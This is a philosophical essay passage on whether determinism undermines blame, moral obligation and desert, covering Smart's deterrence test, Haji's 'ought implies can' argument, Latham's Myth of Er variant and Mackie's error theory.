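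Blame involves more than a low grade, since people don't normally blame a slow runner for being slow. To find what a determinist can say in favour of blame, Smart compared a kleptomaniac with an ordinary thief in his later book. More threats, or a greater certainty of detection, would have stopped the thief but not the kleptomaniac. Punishment can therefore deter the thief and others like him, but not kleptomaniacs. On this account, a determinist can use a person's capacity to respond to threats and arguments as the test of responsibility.

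The test doesn't always match ordinary opinion. Most people are inclined to excuse a burglar whose criminal tendencies come from brain damage. But if threats would still influence him, society has the same reason to deter him as it has to deter any other burglar. Smart also warned that leniency towards the mentally ill could weaken deterrence if sane criminals learned to fool psychiatrists.

In Smart's strangest case, a mad scientist rewires a poet's brain, turning him into an equally happy engineer. The engineer then negligently designs a bridge that collapses and kills people. Smart thought it unclear how far common sense would hold the engineer responsible. He suspected that the ordinary concept of free will is inconsistent, in which case no theory could agree with all of it.

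McCarthy thought that praise and blame require more structure than simple choice, including some classification of actions or outcomes as good or bad. He wasn't sure whether all praise of robots is artificial, but he noted that a person might praise a robot to get it to do more of the same. Praise could work this way on the three-action program if the programmer had it count the words "well done" as 2 extra points. If the program outputs C and receives 5 points and the words "well done", it records a result of 7. With a step size of 0.75, its value for C rises from 5 to 6.5, although C does no more good than before. Anyone who wanted the program to output C could praise it for doing so whether or not C was a good choice, so praise can shape behaviour without grading it accurately.

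This is one reason many philosophers think usefulness is the wrong kind of justification. The philosopher P. F. Strawson described an "optimist", who defends blame and punishment because they regulate behaviour, and a "pessimist", who replies that a person must really deserve them. The pessimist can point out that punishing an innocent person who has been framed might deter thieves just as well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* describes a broadly Kantian approach on which praise and blame are justified because a person freely chose her action, and praising or blaming her recognises her dignity as a rational agent. Giving someone 2 points to make her repeat an action doesn't obviously recognise that dignity.

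Spohn denies that determinism by itself threatens any of this. He says people tie blame to freedom because of a moral view about how to treat one another. Their ancestors held different views, and some other cultures still do. In his view, anyone who concludes from a theory of the will that nobody is to blame commits a *naturalistic fallacy*, an inference from facts alone to values. Physics alone can't settle whom a court should punish, but critics of blame can add a moral premise, for example that it is unfair to make people suffer for what they could not avoid. The inference is then no longer a fallacy, and the dispute is about whether the premise is true and what "could not avoid" means.

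### Does "ought" imply "can"?

The philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji uses a premise of this kind to argue that determinism would eliminate moral obligation. He accepts that things could still be morally good or bad. The first part of his case, somewhat simplified, is short:

1. If determinism is true, nobody can act otherwise than she does.
2. A person has an obligation to do something only if she can do it.
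3. So if determinism is true, nobody ever has an obligation to act otherwise than she does.

This still allows for obligations that people fulfil. To rule those out too, Haji adds that a person is obligated to do something only if she is also able *not* to do it.

Latham's *Determinism, Randomness and Value* suggests in a footnote that a weaker sense of "can", one compatible with determinism, captures the point of the principle that "ought" implies "can". This is plausible if the point is to avoid making useless demands. It is useless to tell a man who can't swim to dive in and rescue a child, because he would fail even if he tried. But the same demand may get a strong swimmer who is hesitating on the bank into the water. She can rescue the child in the sense that she would do so if she decided to, and this is compatible with determinism.

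Haji has a reason for wanting a stronger sense. A woman with a severe phobia of water is like the woman who couldn't bring herself to pick up a spider, and people would normally excuse her for staying on the bank. A determinist can use Smart's test to excuse her but not the hesitating swimmer, because a few words might have got the swimmer into the water, while no demand or argument would have got her in.

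The additional principle, that people can be obliged to do something only if they are able not to do it, is much less attractive. Most parents are psychologically incapable of torturing their children. They may deserve no praise for refraining, but it would be bizarre to infer that they have no obligation to refrain. Demanding the impossible is unreasonable, but that objection doesn't apply to a demand that someone is bound to meet.

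Haji defends the principle partly by appealing to symmetry and partly with a theory that people ought to bring about the best of the worlds open to them. The sun rises tomorrow in all of those worlds, so without some restriction the theory implies that everyone has an obligation to make the sun rise. Haji's principle blocks this result because nobody can prevent the sunrise. But so would the simpler restriction that people have obligations only about things that depend on their intentions. That restriction still allows a parent to have an obligation to keep the child safe, because the child's safety depends on the parent's intentions.

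Without the additional principle, Haji's argument shows at most that determinism would abolish *unfulfilled* obligations. An example from this debate shows how odd that would be. Ada is alone with her uncle when he collapses with a heart attack. If he dies today, she will inherit his fortune, because he hasn't yet changed his will in favour of his two small children. If Ada walks away, it will turn out that she couldn't have called an ambulance and so had no obligation to call one, which seems to let her escape her duty by ignoring it.

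Defenders of the weaker conclusion say it makes little difference to Ada's deliberation. Her reasons for calling are her uncle's life and the welfare of his children, and an obligation isn't a further reason. She also doesn't know that she can't call. Doubting that she can doesn't excuse her from trying, just as a nurse whose hospital has lost power should press the button for the emergency generator even if it might not work.

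This seems correct about Ada before she decides. But if she walks away, her cousins will want to say that she ought to have called, and on this view they would be wrong. They could only say that it would have been better if she had. This would be a large loss, because people use moral language to criticise past actions as well as to decide what to do. Determinists who want to keep this criticism need the weaker sense of "can".

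### The life assigned to a killer

Latham thinks that determinism leaves most values unaffected and undermines only what the paper calls *desert principles*. These imply that how good it is in itself for a person to receive pleasure or pain depends on how virtuous or vicious she is. Punishing a thief may be good because it protects other people, but a desert principle implies that his suffering is good even if it has no further effects.

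Latham tests such principles by adapting the Myth of Er from the end of Plato's *Republic*, in which souls choose their next lives. In Latham's version, each soul receives a life at random, with everything in it settled from birth to death. After living it, the soul has one final experience, which is pleasant or painful depending on how virtuous the life was. Nobody else ever learns of this experience, so it can't deter or teach anyone.

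Suppose a soul draws the life of a cunning serial killer, and then hears that years of torture will follow it. Many of the killer's crimes will be free in the ways compatibilists care about, since he will act on his own desires and respond to reasons. Latham expects readers to think the torture would only add to the injustice of having to lead such a life.

Imagining an innocent soul that exists before its life begins may influence this reaction. Latham therefore replaces the souls with four-year-olds in a kindergarten. Their teacher tells them how their lives will go, and then everyone forgets the conversation. The circumstances the children will face already determine which of them will become killers. It still seems wrong to say that torturing the killers at the end of their lives would be good.

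Latham then extends the argument to pain during a life. If it were good in itself for a killer to suffer just after a murder, it would still be good if his life ended at that moment and everyone forgot what had happened. But the suffering would then be another final experience with no effects. Latham concludes that such suffering can be good only as a means to something else.

A compatibilist can object that the kindergarten still directs our sympathy to the wrong person. The four-year-old is innocent, but the person tortured is an adult who has planned and committed murders. Latham answers that the adult got his vices as arbitrarily as his height and looks, so they are just as irrelevant to how much pleasure or pain he should receive.

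That can't be the whole answer, because Latham treats one other part of the package as relevant. Latham would give any pleasure available at the end of people's lives first to those whose lives contained the least. Suppose a murderer's life has a balance of pleasure over pain of 2, a clerk's 5 and a saint's 9, and there are 7 units to distribute. The murderer gets 3 units to bring him level with the clerk, and the two split the other 4 equally, so they end up with 7 each and the saint stays at 9. The murderer's suffering was as arbitrary as his wickedness, yet he gets the largest share because of it. Latham can say that the aim is to correct an unfair distribution of pleasure, which makes past pleasure relevant but not virtue. Someone who believes in desert will dispute this aim.

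Chance wouldn't make desert possible either. Suppose a dice roll sometimes determined whether the killer committed a crime. It would be strange if rolling a six made it good to torture him. Latham makes this argument against philosophers such as Robert Kane, who hold that people can be ultimately responsible for their decisions if indeterminism enters at the right place. If Latham is right, desert would require agents with a power to influence events that neither deterministic nor probabilistic laws govern, and even that might not be enough.

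Pereboom reaches a similar conclusion, starting with the example of a man whom a neuroscientist has created and manipulated. The man satisfies every compatibilist condition for freedom but doesn't seem responsible for what he does. Pereboom changes the example in small steps until it is an ordinary action in a deterministic world, and argues that none of the steps makes a moral difference.

Latham reports that Pereboom thinks nobody deserves praise or blame without free will, but that encouragement and admonishment remain appropriate. A teacher can still tell a lazy pupil that his essay is poor, that he should have started earlier, and that he will lose his free afternoon if it happens again, but not that it would be good in itself for him to be miserable.

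Whether this leaves out anything important depends partly on what words such as "praise" and "indignation" mean. Latham points out that someone who praises Farisa may mean only that she acted rightly and that nobody forced her, or may also mean that it would be good in itself for her to be rewarded. Only the claim about reward conflicts with determinism. "Indignation" is similarly ambiguous. Someone who has abandoned every belief in desert can still be annoyed when a man pushes into a queue, and Latham is willing to call that indignation.

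The loss would still have practical consequences. Many people think large differences in income are fair partly because hard work deserves a reward. If Latham's argument succeeds, they need another defence of those differences, such as evidence that high pay encourages useful work.

### Useful and false

A value judgement can guide action in a deterministic world without being true. If the program's value for C is 5 when C would have brought in 9, the 5 still helps to determine the output. Similarly, a sailor who thinks it unlucky to leave port on a Friday stays at home because of a false belief.

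Some philosophers think this is the normal condition of moral judgements. According to *error theory*, which J. L. Mackie made famous in the 1970s, someone who says "Stealing is wrong" is claiming that people are objectively required not to steal, and the claim is false because there are no such requirements. An error theorist can still agree that people steal less because they believe it. The argument doesn't depend on determinism and would apply equally in James's world of chance.

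The effects of evaluation therefore can't show that any particular evaluation is correct. If the traveller wants to arrive sooner, the timetable can be enough to make it true that the early train is better for her purpose. "Ada ought to call an ambulance" needs more justification, because it implies that her uncle's life should matter to her even if she prefers the money. Philosophers who defend such claims have to answer the error theorist whether or not the world is deterministic.

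A belief about desert could be useful even if it is false. For example, believing that thieves deserve to suffer might make people more willing to report them, and so reduce theft. If Latham is right, that belief is still false. Latham suspects that such thoughts are too deeply entrenched for people to shed easily, but thinks that people could design courts and tax systems without relying on them. Individuals may sometimes manage without them too. A student who fails an exam and thinks "I deserved that" may work harder for the next one. The thought that more work would have got her a pass could have the same effect, and it can be true even if her failure isn't good in itself.
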